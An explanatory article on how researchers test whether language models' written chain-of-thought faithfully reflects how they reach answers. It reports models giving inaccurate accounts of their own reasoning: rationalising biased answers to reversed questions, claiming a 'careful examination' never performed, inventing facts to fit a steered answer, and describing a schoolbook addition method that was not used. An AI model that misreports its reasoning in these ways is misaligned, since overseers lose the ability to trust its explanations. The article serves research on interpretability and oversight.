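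## Whether the contradiction shows unfaithful reasoning

Suppose a model writes "3 × 7 = 21, 21 − 5 = 16" and then, in a fresh context, denies that the boxes hold 21 pens. The denial is only weak evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that the model actually got 16 some other way. Researchers have more direct ways to test for this.

### Faithful, correct and consistent

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge might trust a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend because the explanation sounds sensible, even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

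Faithfulness is also different from correctness and consistency.

| | What it compares the working with | How the pens working could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The facts | It says that 3 × 7 = 24. |
| **Consistent** | The model's other answers | It says that 3 × 7 = 21, which the model later denies. |
| **Faithful** | The process that produced the answer | It says that 3 × 7 = 21, but the model remembered the 16 from its training data. |

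A model's written working can contain mistakes and still be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. This would be true if a model actually got 24 from 3 × 7 and then 16 from 24 − 5, and wrote down both steps. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using an answer key to test faithfulness. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses a similar test, defining reasoning as unfaithful whenever wrong reasoning leads to a right answer or right reasoning leads to a wrong one. On one set of logic problems, 17 of 50 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B met that definition, but that count doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

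Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a strict enough test will always find a mismatch.

### From a denied step to an unused one

The user's suspicion about the pens rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model's written reasoning includes the step 3 × 7 = 21.
2. In a fresh context, the model denies that the boxes hold 21 pens.
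3. A model that had used the 21 to reach its answer would affirm it in a fresh context.
4. Therefore, the model did not use the 21, and its written reasoning is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and an experimenter can observe the first two, but the third is false. A model can use the 21 and later deny it because it tends to answer "no" or takes the question to be about the pens that are left. It may also work out the product too late to use it in a one-word answer, as happened with sums in the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied. A fresh context also removes the written "21", which the model could read when it worked out the next step.

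A weaker version of the premise is more believable, namely that a model is less likely to deny a step it has used. A denial would then be some evidence that the model did not use the step. How much depends on two rates:

odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial | step not used) ÷ P(denial | step used)

Suppose a model skips the step in 20% of its solutions, and later denies the step 20% of the time when it skipped it and 10% of the time when it used it. A denial then raises the probability that the model skipped the step from 20% to 33%, so the model probably still used it. These numbers are invented. To measure the real ones, an experimenter would need another way to tell whether the model had used the step.

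### What consistency tests measure

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many published tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. The tests typically edit a model's input and check whether its answers and explanations still agree. But a model could produce consistent answers and explanations using separate parameters for each, or contradict itself while using the same parameters for both.

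Parcalabescu and Frank nevertheless call self-consistency a necessary condition for faithfulness. This condition can't apply to every pair of answers a model gives. A denial in a new conversation comes from a separate process, so it doesn't make the model's earlier description of how it reached 16 less accurate.

One study ran existing tests of faithfulness on 11 open models. LLaMA-2 7B passed one test on 2% of a set of logic puzzles and another on 67%, which would be strange if both measured the same property. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed two tests on all of the puzzles and three others on none. Its answers stayed the same despite the edits made in the tests, which some tests count as faithful and others as unfaithful.

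Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Their method requires no edits, but they don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

Researchers still use consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness. One test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then shows the edited version to the model in a separate session. If the model switches to that answer, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But a model may follow an argument in its prompt even if it reached its original answer in another way.

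### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing what the models wrote. They used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is "yes" and to the other "no". The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers collected ten responses to each question.

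They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

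| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 13.49% | **DeepSeek V3** | 1.23% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 7.42% | **ChatGPT-4o** | 0.49% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 6.54% | **Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2** | 0.45% |
| **Qwen 32B** | 4.50% | **DeepSeek R1** | 0.37% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B (base model)** | 3.25% | **GPT-4o (August 2024)** | 0.37% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.17% | **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens** | 0.25% |
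| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 2.09% | **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.14% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking** | 1.84% | **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens** | 0.04% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The low rates are also uncertain because some questions were ambiguous. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 2% of the pairs were ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o mini's 13%, but nine of the rates in the table are below 2%. One of the pairs counted against Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the areas of two cities, including Mérida, whose area is either 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source.

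Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" influences the answer and the model then writes reasoning to support it. They acknowledge that each wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts and reason from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in all 25 attempts that the film *Taal* came out after *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out after *Taal*. It gave *Puratchikkaaran* different dates to fit each answer, and separate questions showed that it couldn't recall the real one. It may have invented a date to support a "yes", or guessed a date and faithfully reasoned from it.

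For the typical model, in 18% of unfaithful pairs the model kept its facts but changed its argument, so different facts can't explain these cases. That figure is rough because the AI that labelled the pairs agreed with people only slightly more often than chance about whether an argument had changed.

Some evidence suggests that the lean comes before the reasoning. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe applied before the reasoning began accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different kinds of question. This suggests that, for step judgements too, letting a model reason before its verdict may not remove its lean, because the model may simply write an argument for the answer it already favours.

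### Steps that a model itself calls illogical

A second experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues is closer to the pens example, because the models reached correct final answers and then judged their own steps. The researchers tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, checked the steps of each correct solution for obviously invalid deductions that the solution relied on without acknowledgement. The researchers then reviewed the suspicious solutions by hand.

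One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, tried one set of values for a, b and c with n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, it agreed that this step was an obviously invalid deduction.

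| Model | Correct solutions | With a confirmed illogical shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking** | 114 | 5 | 4% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| **DeepSeek R1 (reasoning)** | 172 | 2 | 1% |
| **Qwen 72B** | 41 | 10 | 24% |
| **QwQ 32B (reasoning)** | 115 | 1 | 1% |

The shares for the last two models are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ 32B, apparently because each count was divided by the other model's number of correct solutions.

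The models' judgements of their own solutions should be interpreted with caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of the other 56. It did better on individual steps, rejecting 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts and only about 7% of the other steps. Some of this agreement is expected because the same model, with thinking on, had originally identified the shortcuts. Qwen 72B recognised only 3 of its 14 shortcuts.

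Here the written step was wrong and the separate judgement was right, the reverse of the pens example. But the argument has the same gap, because a model might have relied on a bad step and identified the flaw only when asked, in which case its solution faithfully recorded bad reasoning. The claim of "careful examination" is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the solution shows no such work.

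### Changing a written step

A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four versions, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, reword its beginning or replace all of it with dots.

In the pens example, an experimenter could change the written step to "3 × 7 = 24" and let the model continue. If it answers 19, its answer depends on the number in the text. If it still answers 16, it may have either ignored the text or corrected the mistake.

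Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the test assumes the model needs its written reasoning. A model that can solve the pens problem without writing anything may get 16 both ways and use its own result instead of the altered text. So an experimenter should first check whether the model can solve the problem without written reasoning. If it can't, altering the text is a much better test.

A reasoning step can be faithful even if it has no effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps may have been double-checks. Removing a check that confirms the answer doesn't change the answer, even if the model did carry out the check.

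### Answers worked out along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained probes to read the values of A and B from the models' activations at each point in the text.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, the probes recovered the value of B about 50% of the time and the value of A 18% of the time. Once it was writing, they recovered B every time and A 97% of the time. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included an equation that the answer didn't depend on, the probes recovered its result at most 44% of the time, so the model may not have worked it out.

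The researchers then kept the text unchanged and used activation patching to find which part of it the answer depended on. Qwen2.5-7B often gave another problem's answer when they inserted that problem's activations at the written steps, but its answer rarely changed when they inserted them at the question. The model was therefore using its written steps, mainly the most recent ones.

This is good evidence of faithful reasoning, but it comes from a simple setting. All the values were single digits, and worked examples in the prompt showed the models exactly how to set out the steps. The researchers limited their claim to the link between the written reasoning and the final answer, and did not test whether something in the network had already determined what the model would write.

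### Answers settled in advance

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that a model's final answer is often predictable before its reasoning starts. They gave five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They used a probe to predict each final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning.

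The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting anachronisms** | 75% | 87% | 1.00 |
| **Logical deduction** | 78% | 89% | 0.78 |
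| **Judging social behaviour** | 87% | 86% | 1.00 |
| **Sports plausibility** | 80% | 87% | 0.96 |

Cox and colleagues argue that the probes did worst on logical deduction because the models depended most on their reasoning there. The anachronism results fit this explanation less well. Reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. The model may already have distinguished the two kinds of case but given one answer too often when it had to reply at once. Reasoning might then have corrected this bias without improving the model's ability to distinguish the cases.

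Predicting an answer in advance doesn't prove the reasoning was irrelevant, because a first guess and a careful calculation can agree. The researchers therefore pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. This reversed more than half of the answers in many cases, and always worked better than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the model invented false facts to support the new answer. Sometimes it listed true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning.

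But the push continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made beforehand. The push also rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model the researchers tested.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kudo and colleagues note that most tasks in an earlier version of Cox's work can be answered from general knowledge, whereas their own arithmetic problems have to be worked out. A small model may need to write down the 21 pens to reach 16, while a newer one may have the answer before it writes anything. The same written working could then be faithful in the small model but play little part in how the newer one reaches its answer.

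### Right answers by the wrong method

A written solution can also accurately describe the model's method even when that method is invalid. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer through a shortcut that skips the reasoning a problem is meant to test. The shortcut might be a guess, a numerical search or a formula the model recalls instead of deriving.

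A panel of AI models judged 3,528 solutions that eleven models had written to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel did not see the correct answers. It flagged 28% of solutions to competition problems and 37% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, compared with 2% for easy problems. The table shows how often the panel flagged correct answers.

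| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 44% | 8% |
| **Kimi K3** | 47% | 11% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 48% | 21% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 42% | 21% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 34% | 24% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 10% | 44% |

Ren and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the other solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would underestimate the shortcut rate only if the true rate were above about 30%. If the true rate were 10%, the panel would flag about 21% of solutions, the same share it flagged for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The panel probably wrongly flags fewer solutions on easier material, given how few easy solutions it flagged overall, but most of the rates in the table could still be too high.

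The panel saw only the written solutions, so the study measures whether the methods were valid, not whether the reasoning was faithful. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory. But the model described its search, so the solution may be faithful. The matching product also proves the answer is correct, since a number has only one prime factorisation.

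The study supports the idea that a model can get the right answer without being able to do the intended steps. When the researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. A model that finds an answer by searching may therefore misjudge a step of the intended solution, even if it describes its own method accurately.

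### When the model wrote no reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. This explanation was unfaithful, but its arithmetic was correct and consistent with the answer, so checking for contradictions would not have revealed the problem.

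If the model answers the pens problem with only "16", there is no written reasoning that could be faithful or unfaithful. Its later denial of the 21 can contradict that answer, but the denial is a claim about the pens, not about how the model reached 16. One can still ask whether the network used the 21 internally, but that is a question about direct computation.
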